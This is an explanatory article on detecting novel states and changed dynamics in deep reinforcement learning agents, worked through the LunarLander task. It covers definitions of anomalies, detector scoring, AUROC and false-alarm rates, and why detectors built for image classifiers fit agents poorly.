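# Detecting novel states and dynamics in deep reinforcement learning agents

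## Reinforcement learning agents and the problem of recognising the unfamiliar

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. These agents can perform very well in the conditions they trained in. When conditions change, they keep acting, usually with no outward sign that anything is wrong. Novelty detection is the attempt to notice the change while the agent is running.

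A small example is LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that researchers often use to test learning methods. The agent must land the craft gently on a pad at coordinates (0, 0). At every time step it receives eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, rate of rotation, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. It then chooses one of four actions: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine or fire the right engine. A tutorial page titled *Gymnasium*, after the software library that contains the game, gives one set of initial readings: 0.005, 1.407, 0.507, −0.153, −0.006, −0.115, 0, 0. This lander is high and almost directly above the pad, drifting sideways, starting to fall, and nearly upright, with both legs in the air.

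*Lunar Lander*, the Farama Foundation's official documentation, gives the rules for the rewards. The reward at each step goes up as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and straightens. Each leg on the ground adds ten points, and each step of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3. On its last step, the craft gains 100 points if it comes to rest and loses 100 if it crashes or leaves the screen. An *episode* is one attempt, from the random push at the top of the screen to the landing, crash, exit or 1,000-step limit. The *return* is the sum of the episode's rewards, and a return of at least 200 counts as a solution.

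### The lander as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the *Markov decision process*. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$ and a reward function $R$. The transition probabilities are the *dynamics*, where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A *transition* is one such step, consisting of the state, the action and the next state, and a *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode.

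"Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, as Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts it. This is why the lander's eight numbers include velocity. Two craft at the same height, one rising and one falling, will be in different places a moment later, so position alone is not enough.

Strictly, the eight numbers are an *observation*, not the full state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the environment's true internal state from the agent's observation of it, which may be partial or noisy. In LunarLander the two differ slightly. An older version of the simulator's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, draws new random terrain on either side of the pad for every episode, and none of the eight numbers describes it. Papers on detection often call the observation the "state", which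 does little harm until a sensor fails and the difference becomes central.

### A network that always returns an action

The *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) trained a deep Q-network, a common type of policy, for this lander. A deep Q-network is a *value network*, which estimates $Q(s, a)$ for a state $s$ and each possible action $a$. $Q(s, a)$ is the total future reward to expect from taking $a$ now and acting well afterwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the design, gave the network a separate output for each action, so that a single pass produces all the estimates. The lander's network therefore takes in eight numbers and outputs four, and the policy takes the action with the largest estimate.

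Training adjusts the network one batch of remembered transitions at a time. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it pushes $Q(s, a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate of what the next state is worth. The discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.99, shrinks rewards that lie further off. Mittag and colleagues ran this for 210,000 steps. At the simulator's rate of 50 steps per second that is 70 minutes of flight, and the result is a competent pilot, with an average return of about 230 over 30 episodes. They then froze the network.

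Suppose the tilt sensor breaks and reports 300 radians. The network does the same multiplications and additions, produces four numbers, and the engine with the largest number fires. The network has no fifth output for "unfamiliar input" because the training rule above doesn't require one.

The four values do not reliably show whether a state is unfamiliar. A low value means only that the network predicts a poor outcome, which may be accurate in a familiar bad situation. Training constrained the outputs at the transitions in its data and, because the network is smooth, near them. Further away, the outputs are whatever the weights happen to produce, and they can be high. The chosen action may still be right, since networks do sometimes generalise well, but an observer who sees only the engine command cannot tell a good extrapolation from a bad one.

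### The agent's part in producing its own inputs

Which inputs are familiar depends on where the agent has been. The *visitation distribution* makes this precise by recording how often a policy reaches each state when it runs in a given environment. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard version, which discounts later steps:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, p_t^\pi(s).$$

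Here $p_t^\pi(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ has brought the environment to state $s$ at step $t$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the total equal one. For monitoring a whole episode, it is more useful to weight every step equally. The probabilities $p_t^\pi$ depend on the starting conditions, the dynamics and the policy, so a change in any of them changes the distribution. Early in training, the lander often tumbles and crashes, while the finished policy should spend most of its time upright in a corridor above the pad. A tilted, fast-falling state may therefore appear in the training data even though the finished policy almost never reaches it.

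Even a single action shows the policy's influence. In the opening readings above, vertical velocity is −0.153. By the constants in *lunar_lander.py*, one step of coasting lets gravity lower it to about −0.180, while one step of firing the main engine raises it to about −0.133. This small difference persists, so after another second of identical actions, the craft that fired first would be about 0.05 higher on a scale where the descent starts at 1.4.

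They would probably act differently, too. The network receives different numbers in the two cases from the second step on, so eventually it gives the largest value to a different engine, and that choice changes every later input.

Unlike an image classifier, whose next picture is supplied by somebody else, a reinforcement learning agent influences its next state through its actions. This can help the agent, since a competent policy that meets an unusual gust may steer back to states it knows. It can also harm the agent. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent which cannot identify a shift keeps acting outside the conditions it trained for, and each action affects the next state. A small disturbance can therefore lead to states that neither the disturbance nor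 the policy would have produced alone.

### What a detector is

Since the policy gives no warning, researchers add a separate detector. The detector uses a model fitted to *clean episodes*, which are run in the training conditions with nothing wrong. At each time step it computes an *anomaly score* from the model, with higher scores for more unusual steps. It raises an alarm when the score is at or above a *threshold*.

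The fitted model can be very simple. One could record the lander's tilt over thirty clean episodes, the number Mittag and colleagues use to fit their detectors in OOD-RL-Bench, and keep only the mean and standard deviation. The score of a new step is then the number of standard deviations between its tilt and the mean. More elaborate detectors score the whole transition, so they cannot score step $t$ until the next state arrives at $t+1$. The frozen policy is used only to generate the flights.

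A common choice of threshold is a high percentile of the scores on clean episodes. These should not be the episodes used to fit the model, because the model matches those slightly too closely. Their scores run low, so a threshold taken from them would produce too many false alarms on new clean flights. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of anomalies, which is useful because nobody can collect examples of every fault in advance. Without such examples, the threshold sets the false alarm rate, but the proportion of faults the detector will catch remains unknown.

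### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose a detector gives five clean steps the scores 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6. In another episode a fault begins at step 100, and the scores at steps 100 to 104 are 0.8, 1.3, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.0. The faulty steps tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the overlap without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The score 0.8 is higher than two of the clean scores, 1.3 and 1.5 are each higher than four, and 2.2 and 3.0 are each higher than all five. The anomalous score is therefore higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a detector that scored every anomalous step above every clean one would get 1.

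An alarm needs a threshold, and each threshold strikes its own bargain:

| Threshold | Clean steps that raise an alarm | Anomalous steps that raise an alarm | First alarm after the fault begins | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | step 100 | 0 steps |
| 1.4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | step 102 | 2 steps |
| 2.0 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | step 103 | 3 steps |

The per-step *false-positive rate* is the share of clean steps that raise an alarm. The *detection delay* is the number of steps from the start of the anomaly to the first alarm. A stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate but usually lengthens the delay.

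To compare detectors at a similar operating point, researchers often report the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. This is the share of clean steps that score at or above the highest threshold that still catches at least 95% of anomalous steps. With only five anomalous steps, the threshold must catch all of them, so it has to drop to 0.8. The false-positive rate is then 60%, which looks much worse than one might expect from an AUROC of 0.80.

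AUROC also ignores the order in which scores arrive. If the same five anomalous scores had arrived in reverse, with 3.0 at step 100, the AUROC would still be 0.80, but the delay would be zero at every threshold in the table. A good AUROC therefore does not guarantee a prompt alarm, or any alarm at all at the threshold in use. Measuring delay also requires a rule for episodes in which the alarm never comes. OOD-RL-Bench runs episodes of up to 500 steps with the fault starting at step 166, and it records a missed fault as a delay of 334 steps, the rest of the episode. Clean scores also tend to drift during an episode, so careful evaluators compare each anomalous score with a clean score from the same time step (a matched-time comparison).

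False-positive rates need a unit, such as per step or per episode. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% per step would raise at least one false alarm in more than 99% of clean 500-step episodes if the steps were independent. Scores at neighbouring steps resemble each other, so false alarms cluster and the true share would be lower, but it could still be far too high for operators to keep paying attention. The share of clean episodes with an alarm therefore reflects an operator's experience better than the per-step rate.

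### Lack of data and plain chance

A step can surprise a detector for two different reasons. One is randomness in the environment, and the lander's main engine is a clear example. At every step the simulator draws random numbers that shift the point and strength of the engine's kick. Starting from the readings above, one burn can leave the vertical velocity anywhere between about −0.16 and −0.11. More flying would not narrow that range, because the randomness is part of the environment. When the lander coasts with the wind switched off, which is the default, the next reading is almost entirely predictable.

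The other kind, *epistemic uncertainty*, comes from lack of data. The lander may have spent only a handful of steps upside down close to the ground, so any model of what happens there is a guess that more experience would improve. This uncertainty is useful for detecting novelty because, as Nasvytis and colleagues note of the earliest practical work on the problem, it tends to be higher where data are sparse. One common way to estimate it is to train several networks on the same data and measure how far their predictions disagree.

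A detector that confuses ordinary variation with novelty will misfire. Suppose a detector scores each step by the raw error of its velocity prediction. An error of 0.02 is routine after a main-engine burn but very strange after a coasting step, so a single threshold on the raw error either raises many false alarms during engine burns or misses real trouble while the craft coasts. Dividing each error by the normal spread of errors for that action fixes this case.

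An agent can also meet novelty in states that its training data cover well. If the simulator's gravity rises from 10 to 12, which is a dynamics anomaly rather than a sensory one like the broken tilt sensor, the craft may still pass through familiar positions and speeds. A coasting step now changes the velocity reading by 0.032 instead of 0.027. That difference is smaller than the variation in a single engine burn, so one step with the engine firing would rarely reveal the change in gravity, but a run of coasting steps would.

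### What the alarm is for

A monitor is useful when something better than the policy is available to take over. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that parks itself at the side of the road, and Mittag and colleagues list deferring, intervening and reverting to a safe controller. Any such *fallback* needs time to work. If the lander's engines failed at the opening readings above, the craft would reach the ground in roughly 60 steps, a little over a second, so a correct alarm at step 100 would come too late to help.

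## What counts as novel for an agent that acts

A novelty alarm needs a rule for what counts as novel, and researchers have proposed several conflicting ones. The strictest counts everything the agent did not meet in training. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) see its appeal for safety, since training has already shown how the agent behaves in every familiar situation. But the lander's eight readings are continuous numbers, and two flights practically never produce the same set, so nearly every step of every clean flight would count as novel.

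One way to loosen the rule is to count a state as novel only if it lies far from the training states. This causes problems for whole flights. Haider and colleagues point out that if one adds up the distances at each step, a flight with a normal shape that runs to one side of the training flights can score as more novel than an erratic flight that stays close to them.

Another way is to ask what has changed. Wibowo (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, splits one step of interaction into five parts: where the episode starts, how the sensors turn the state into an observation, how the policy's decision becomes an action, how the environment moves, and how it hands out reward. For the opening step of an episode, one can write the five parts as a product of probabilities:

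$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = \mu(s)\;O(o\mid s)\;\pi(a\mid o)\;P(s'\mid s,a)\;R(r\mid s,a,s').$$

A change in any of the five factors is a source of novelty. The first state is drawn from the starting distribution $\mu$, and later states result from earlier steps. The visitation distribution is therefore an effect of the factors, and Wibowo argues that many existing definitions compare such effects and mistake them for sources.

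### Faulty sensors and changed dynamics

Nasvytis and colleagues base their definitions on two of the five parts. A *sensory anomaly* is a perturbation that changes the agent's observations but not the dynamics. A *semantic anomaly*, more plainly called a dynamics anomaly, is one that changes the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$. *Generalized out-of-distribution detection* means finding either kind. A sensory anomaly can also make the agent's task *partially observable*, meaning an observation no longer contains everything the agent needs. With a dead tilt sensor, for example, an upright craft and a tipping one may look identical.

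Some events change both what an agent observes and how its environment behaves. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in a heavy hailstorm, where ice spoils the camera images and makes the road slippery.

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, had already made much the same distinction, between "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" faults. Their results also show that sensor faults affect more than the readings. They trained a lander that earned an average return of 213.5 in normal conditions. When they set a sensor to zero partway through the flight, the average fell to 124.4, although the physics was the same and they never altered more than a fifth of the readings. The policy acts on what it reads, so a false reading soon takes the craft to places it would not otherwise visit. An observer who sees only the unusual positions cannot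 tell whether a sensor failed or the dynamics changed.

### Unfamiliar states in an unchanged world

A lander can also reach an unfamiliar state while its sensors and the physics stay the same, a case that neither kind of anomaly covers. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) execution, the first of which includes this case. *State-based OOD execution* occurs when the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training. *Environment-based OOD execution* occurs when the agent runs in an environment whose transition function differs from that of its training environment.

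Whether a state occurs "too rarely" depends on the reference set. The two natural candidates are the training data, which cover the situations the network had a chance to learn, and thirty clean flights of the finished policy, which represent normal operation. The tilted, fast-falling states of the lander's early crashes are familiar compared with the training data but novel compared with the clean flights. Even if a state is in the training data, the network may not handle it well, because, as Haider and colleagues note, a network can learn a situation badly or forget it later.

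Prashant and colleagues then look for a single condition that covers both of their kinds. Write $P_{\text{train}}$ for the transition probabilities as the agent experienced them in training, and $P_{\text{dep}}$ for those it meets after deployment. Their first candidate counts a transition from $s$ to $s'$ as out-of-distribution when

$$\Pr\big(P_{\text{train}}(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) \neq P_{\text{dep}}(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\big) > \delta,$$

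where $\delta$ is a tolerance. Since $P_{\text{train}}$ is a record of experience, a state with hardly any experience can fail the comparison even if the physics never changed. They reject this version because a state with very random outcomes passes it, provided that training recorded the randomness correctly. Their final condition compares the next state with the average next state in training:

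$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}[\,\cdot \mid s, \pi(s)] \neq s'\big) > \delta.$$

Taken literally, this definition counts any departure from the average outcome as novel, including ordinary chance. A burn of the lander's main engine almost never produces exactly the average result, so nearly every burn would qualify. The detector avoids this problem by checking whether a learned model's error is large compared with its errors on clean transitions. Its aim is still unusual, because it is meant to flag states whose outcomes are so random that the action hardly matters, however often the agent has been there. Flagging such states may well be useful, but "risky" describes them better than "novel", since more training would not make them any less random.

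They also claim that existing detectors based on transitions cannot recognise unfamiliar states. Their own experiments do not test this, because they leave those scores blank for two such detectors, saying that nobody designed them for the purpose. Haider and colleagues provide a better test. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it, which it did in 99 of 100 clean episodes, and then altered the task without retraining the arm. When the box started near the edges of the table and the physics stayed the same, a detector that measured the distance to recorded clean states reached an AUROC of 0.83, and a detector that predicted the next state reached 0.77. The second score is still well above chance, probably because a model with little data about a region also predicts badly there. With a box twenty times heavier, the next-state detector scored slightly higher, 0.78 against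 0.76, but the gap is too small to mean much.

### Unfamiliar contexts

*Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) starts from the conditions under which the agent operates, called the *context*. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) introduced the idea with cases such as diabetes patients, whose age and gender affect how their sugar levels change but stay the same while a doctor measures those levels. For the lander, the context would include gravity, wind strength and engine power.

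The formal model is the *block contextual Markov decision process*. Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, define it by a set of contexts $\mathcal{C}$, the usual states and actions, a set of observations, and a function $\mathcal{M}$ that gives each context $c$ its own rewards, transition function and observation space:

$$\mathcal{M}(c) = \{R^c, T^c, \mathcal{O}^c\}.$$

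"Block" refers to the assumption, spelled out in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019), that each observation can come from only one underlying state. Many camera images may show the same state in different light, but no image can come from two different states.

Müller and colleagues keep the transition function and the state space, and leave out the reward, which they expect to be unavailable after deployment. They divide $\mathcal{C}$ into normal and anomalous contexts, with no overlap and nothing left over. The task is to find a function $p$ for which

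$$p(c) > p(c') \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{normal}} \text{ and } c' \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{anomalous}}.$$

The detector does not observe $c$, so it has to infer from the agent's experience whether the context is familiar. In the 2015 model the context stays fixed for a whole trajectory, but here it may change within an episode, because a safety monitor has to detect novelty within steps rather than episodes.

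This definition usefully requires someone to decide which contexts are normal. If the designer trains the lander on every gravity from 9 to 12, a gravity of 11 is normal. Müller and colleagues compare this with specifying an "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which a system must be safe. A test that only checks whether transition probabilities have changed does not define such a range.

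The definition also has two weaknesses. First, a dead sensor breaks the block assumption, since one reading now fits many states. Second, the context must be *identifiable*. In Sodhani and colleagues' version, some fixed number $k$ of transitions must be enough to estimate $c$ to within a small error, but a given policy is not guaranteed to produce transitions that reveal the context.

### How a change arrives and where it comes from

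All these definitions concern what has changed. The course of the change over time matters too, and it cuts across them.

A change can be sudden or gradual. In one of the lander tests by Mittag and colleagues, every movement of the craft suddenly grows by a fixed factor. In another, the factor climbs over 200 steps, or four seconds of flight. The same detector did best on both, with an AUROC of 0.927 on the sudden change and 0.869 on the gradual one. Some of that gap may come from the labels, because the benchmark counts every step after the onset as anomalous, including the early steps of the climb, when the movements have barely changed. In their formal model, Sodhani and colleagues assume that the context changes smoothly, which suits wear and drift but not an engine that fails in an instant.

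A change can also be brief or lasting. A gust might blow for ten steps and leave the lander tilted and off course for another hundred, so the state stays unfamiliar after the disturbance ends. Danesh and Fern, and Mittag and colleagues, let each fault run to the end of the episode, so their scores don't measure how well a detector catches brief faults. Errors may be independent from step to step, like electrical noise, or correlated, like those from a smudged lens, which affects every image in the same way.

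Finally, the agent may cause the change itself. Sodhani and colleagues contrast *passive* non-stationarity, such as snow on a road, with *active* non-stationarity, such as a cleaning robot that trips over the carpet. Müller and colleagues describe a mixture of the two, in which somebody moves a shelf, a robot drives over it, and the fallen products block and damage the robot. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) distinguishes models in which the context is drawn once per episode, evolves on its own, or also depends on the agent's states and actions. If the agent's actions affect the context, a fault rate measured under one policy may not hold for another.

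### Five hard cases

Five situations for the lander show where the definitions part. In each one, assume that the craft is otherwise working normally.

| Case | Nasvytis and colleagues | Prashant and colleagues | Müller and colleagues | What a detector would have to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare gust, from the same wind as in training, carries the craft somewhere new | Not an anomaly | State-based | Familiar context | The current state, and a record of the states that training covered |
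| Readings arrive five steps late, each familiar on its own | Sensory | Environment-based | Unfamiliar, if the context includes the delay | Successive readings together with the commands, or time stamps |
| Gravity rises from 10 to 11, and the policy still lands well | Semantic | Environment-based | Depends on which gravities count as normal | Velocity changes over many coasting steps |
| The ground far from the pad turns to ice, and the policy never touches it | Semantic | Environment-based by the verbal definition, but not by either inequality | Unfamiliar, but not identifiable | Contact with the ice, or information from outside |
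| An engine is stuck on, and the log holds only the commanded actions | Semantic if the action is the command, neither kind if it is what the engine did | Environment-based | Unfamiliar | Commands and the readings that follow them, or a sensor on the engine |

Which definitions cover the gust depends on the training conditions. If the lander had trained in still air, the gust would change the dynamics while it blew, and all three definitions would apply. Here the wind follows the same random process as in training, so only a definition based on states applies.

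The delay is hard to detect for the opposite reason, because every state looks normal. Five steps is a tenth of a second. Suppose the craft was coasting and the policy now fires the main engine. A burn normally changes the vertical velocity reading by between about −0.01 and +0.04 in one step. The delayed reading still shows the coasting from five steps ago, a change of −0.027, which no burn would produce. But whenever the current command matches the one from five steps earlier, the transition looks normal, so the evidence appears only around engine changes. When Mittag and colleagues delayed recorded readings by up to ten steps, their best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.697.

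With gravity at 11, each coasting step differs from normal by even less than in the earlier example of gravity at 12. This is still an anomaly by the definitions of Nasvytis and colleagues, which set no minimum size. One could instead call two situations alike when they lead to similar future reward, which is one of the options that Haider and colleagues list. A change that the policy handles would then not be novel. But the reward is rarely available after deployment, and it is not safe to guess which changes a policy will handle. When Danesh and Fern set the lander's gravity to values between 9 and 10, close to normal, the average return fell from 213.5 to 100.5.

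With the ice, the verbal definition and the mathematics of Prashant and colleagues come apart. The transition function has changed, but their inequalities apply only to transitions that occur, and none of those are different. The measure of difference between contexts that Sodhani and colleagues use goes the other way. It takes the state and action at which the two contexts differ most, wherever that is, so the ice counts in full. For a detector the matter is simple. Every trajectory $\tau$ has the same probability in the old context $c$ and the new one $c'$,

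$$p^{\pi}_{c}(\tau) = p^{\pi}_{c'}(\tau),$$

so no score computed from the agent's data can have an AUROC other than 0.5. The ice may still matter later, if a gust carries the craft onto it.

Whether the stuck engine changes $P(s' \mid s, a)$ depends on what $a$ means. If $a$ is what the engine did, the physics is unchanged and the fault lies between the policy and the engine, in the part that Wibowo calls policy implementation. If $a$ is the command, the same command now has different results, so the dynamics have changed. Papers do not always separate these two meanings. Danesh and Fern classify wind as a change in dynamics, but for the lander they simulate it by overriding half of the sideways engine commands. A detector can use logged commands to find the mismatch, except at steps where the policy happens to select the engine that is stuck. The benchmark by Mittag and colleagues logs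 commands, but its best detector did not use the mismatch. It detected the fault through the resulting states, which were rare in clean flights, and reached an AUROC of 0.919.

### A vocabulary borrowed from image recognition

The terms "sensory" and "semantic" come from research on classifiers, where each example consists of an input $x$, such as a photograph, and a label $y$, such as "cat". *Covariate shift* changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of labels, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given drawings of them. *Semantic shift* changes the labels, as when the same classifier is given a picture of a horse. One objection to applying these terms to a lander is that its data have no labels. Haider and colleagues add that there is usually no known correct output to check the agent against.

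Nasvytis and colleagues regard the missing labels as the main issue. They define each kind of anomaly by its effect on the decision process and then match the kinds by resemblance, treating changed observations as closely related to covariate shift and changed dynamics as very similar to semantic shift. They also point to a practical problem with earlier terminology. Some work reserved "out-of-distribution" for changed dynamics and had no proper term for sensor faults, while other work had terms for both that nobody outside reinforcement learning used.

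This works well as a naming scheme, but the resemblance to image recognition is weaker. A classifier that can only output "cat" or "dog" has no right answer for a horse. Under slightly stronger gravity, the right action is still among the lander's four, and the policy may well choose it. A dead tilt sensor is merely "sensory", yet it can leave the policy no way to work out the right action. The ice is another mismatch. In image recognition, a shift in the labels also shifts the inputs, but ice that the craft never touches changes nothing the agent observes.

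Another way to answer the objection is to supply a label. If the input is a state and an action, the next state can serve as the label, so every recorded transition becomes a labelled example. Covariate shift is then an unfamiliar state or action under unchanged dynamics, as in the gust example. A dynamics anomaly is a change in the relation between input and label, which statisticians call *concept shift*. A sensor fault can cause both kinds of shift at once, because the false readings appear as inputs and as labels. On this reading, the state-based and environment-based kinds of Prashant and colleagues fit the older vocabulary better than the sensory and semantic kinds do, if we set aside their special treatment of randomness.

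## Why detectors built for image classifiers fit agents poorly

Researchers took their first detectors for agents, and the vocabulary, from image recognition. These detectors score one input at a time. *Softmax confidence* uses the softmax function to turn the classifier's output $z_c$ for each class into a probability $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and treats a low largest probability as a sign of novelty. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input $x$ lies from the mean of the nearest class, $\min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c)$, where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ discounts directions in which normal inputs vary a lot. A *density estimate* places a small bump on every training input and sums the bumps to get $\hat p(x)$. The score is $-\log \hat p(x)$, which is high for an input with few training inputs nearby. An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an input and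 rebuilds it as $\hat x$, and the score is the error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. After training on normal inputs, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, though Mittag and colleagues warn that it sometimes rebuilds them well.

Most of these detectors will run on the lander if each set of eight readings is treated as a small image and the class means are replaced with a single mean. But they were designed for photographs, which come sorted into classes, arrive independently of one another, do not depend on the classifier's last output, and usually show any anomaly that is present. A flight can break all four conditions, although in each case there is some argument for using the detectors anyway.

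### Actions are not classes

A classifier should be unsure about a picture that fits none of its classes, so low confidence is evidence of novelty. An agent's network scores actions instead of classes, and its confidence is also often low because several actions are equally good. Suppose the lander is on course and its network gives the four actions the values 80.1, 80.0, 79.9 and 80.0. The largest softmax probability is then 0.28, barely above the 0.25 of a random guess. A confidence detector would raise an alarm, even though the choice of action hardly matters at this step. Now suppose the broken tilt sensor leads to values of 310, 260, 290 and 275. The largest probability is practically 1, so the detector treats the faulty step as normal.

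Confidence computed this way also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward in the game by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes the first set of values to 801, 800, 799 and 800 and raises the confidence from 0.28 to 0.53. For some policies, confidence can't be computed this way because there are no class probabilities. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, each action is a set of six continuous commands.

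An obvious objection is that a policy that outputs probabilities over a list of actions is, mathematically, a classifier. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) treated it as one in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on six Atari games, grouped the observed frames by the action the agent chose, and computed the mean and covariance matrix of the policy network's activations for each group. A frame's score is the Mahalanobis distance from its activations to the nearest action's mean. The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, which such distances follow if each group is Gaussian. The smallest of several distances runs lower than that distribution predicts, so the threshold misses somewhat more anomalous frames than intended.

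Half of the test frames were abnormal, so guessing would score 50%. When an agent trained on Breakout received frames from another game, Asterix, the plain version of the detector labelled 50.4% of the frames correctly. A robust version, which estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered part of the data, reached 90.6%, but it scored only 46.4% when an Asterix agent received frames from Space Invaders. *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024) extended the method to classical control tasks and driving, and added a version that does not rely on the Gaussian assumption.

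So treating actions as classes can work. It is less clear how much the classes themselves contribute, because the closest baseline in the 2021 paper also keeps a separate mean for each action and differs only in sharing one covariance matrix. They may not contribute much, since an agent can take the same action in very different states. A lander may do nothing both when it is high above the pad and when it is at rest on it. The mean of the "do nothing" class then lies somewhere between those states, possibly where the lander rarely is.

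### False alarms come in runs

A threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate per image means what it appears to mean: one normal picture in a hundred raises an alarm. The same rate per step would raise a false alarm in about 99% of clean 500-step flights if the steps were independent, since $1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99$. Scores that cluster bring that figure down, by an amount that depends on how long the clusters last. Suppose that scores move in runs of 25 steps, so that either a whole run raises an alarm or none of it does. A flight then has 20 runs, and the chance falls to

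$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18.$$

In both cases the average flight contains five false-alarm steps. In the first case they are scattered over nearly every flight, while in the second about one flight in five has a burst of 25 or more. To limit false alarms to 5% of clean flights, the per-step rate would have to be about 0.01% in the first case and 0.26% in the second. Choosing the right rate therefore requires knowing how long bursts of false alarms last.

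Dependence also reduces the amount of information in the data. Thirty clean flights of 500 steps supply 15,000 sets of readings, but with dependent runs of 25 steps they carry about as much information as 600 independent sets. Scores also drift during clean flights, which makes a single threshold too strict at one end of the flight and too lax at the other. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues measured how well each detector's score separated the last two-thirds of clean flights from the first third. The AUROC was about 0.67 for Mahalanobis distance, which tended to give late steps more anomalous scores than early ones, and 0.38 for a density estimate, which tended to do the opposite.

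This problem arguably lies in how people set thresholds, not in the detectors. Suppose we record the highest score in each of 20 new clean flights and set the threshold just above the largest. If flights are independent of each other, the next clean flight has at most a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of exceeding that threshold, however strongly the steps within a flight depend on one another. This method is sound, but it may set the threshold very high. In OOD-RL-Bench, the detector with the best average AUROC used a learned dynamics model, and its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data. Its first alarm came after 272 steps on average, out of a possible 334.

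Dependence can also help, because a fault usually lasts and its evidence accumulates. Nasvytis and colleagues object that rules based on one score at a time discard the earlier scores. In a later comparison across six simulated tasks, Mittag and colleagues averaged the last 20 scores of a detector instead of using only the latest. AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.969 on anomalies of medium severity, while the average detection delay grew from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Their detector scored transitions, but the averaging would work on any score.

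### The policy makes its own inputs

Because an agent's actions shape its later inputs, a single mistake can lead to many unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of leaving the states it knows. If inputs were independent, a 500-step episode would contain an average of 0.5 unfamiliar steps. If the policy never returns after leaving, the average is about 107. Competent policies often do recover, so the actual average should lie between these two figures.

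Small deviations also become easier to detect as they grow, but the detector has to wait for the damage to happen. For the stuck engine in OOD-RL-Bench, the density estimate raised its first alarm an average of 45 steps after the fault. A lander whose engines fail at the top of the screen has only about 60 steps left, so that delay would use up most of them.

The agent's influence on its inputs also blurs the meaning of "training data". A deep Q-network learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of remembered transitions. For the lander in OOD-RL-Bench the buffer held 100,000 transitions, and training lasted 210,000 steps. By the end, new transitions had overwritten the first 110,000, presumably including many of the early crashes. The rest came from a policy that kept changing while it collected them, so the buffer's distribution is a mixture,

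$$d_{\text{buffer}}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(s),$$

where $N$ is the number of stored transitions and $p_i(s)$ is the probability that the policy in use when the $i$-th one was collected would be in state $s$ at that moment. No single policy produces this distribution. A density estimate fitted to it can err in both directions. It accepts states that only an earlier, clumsier policy reached, and it rejects states that shaped the network's weights but have since dropped out of the buffer.

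The usual way to give the detector a well-defined reference is to freeze the policy and collect new flights, as Mittag and colleagues do. This works at least in a simulator, where flights are easy to collect. Müller and colleagues point out that it is hard to know how many flights are enough, and that collecting them becomes a problem when each is expensive. Any later change to the policy means collecting them again. Zhang and colleagues ran their detector while the agent was still learning, so they had to keep re-estimating the means and covariances over a moving window of recent data. With a frozen policy, the Mahalanobis detectors had beaten detectors that used simpler distances, but they no longer did so consistently, possibly because the covariance estimates were noisy, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

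### Nothing odd in any single reading

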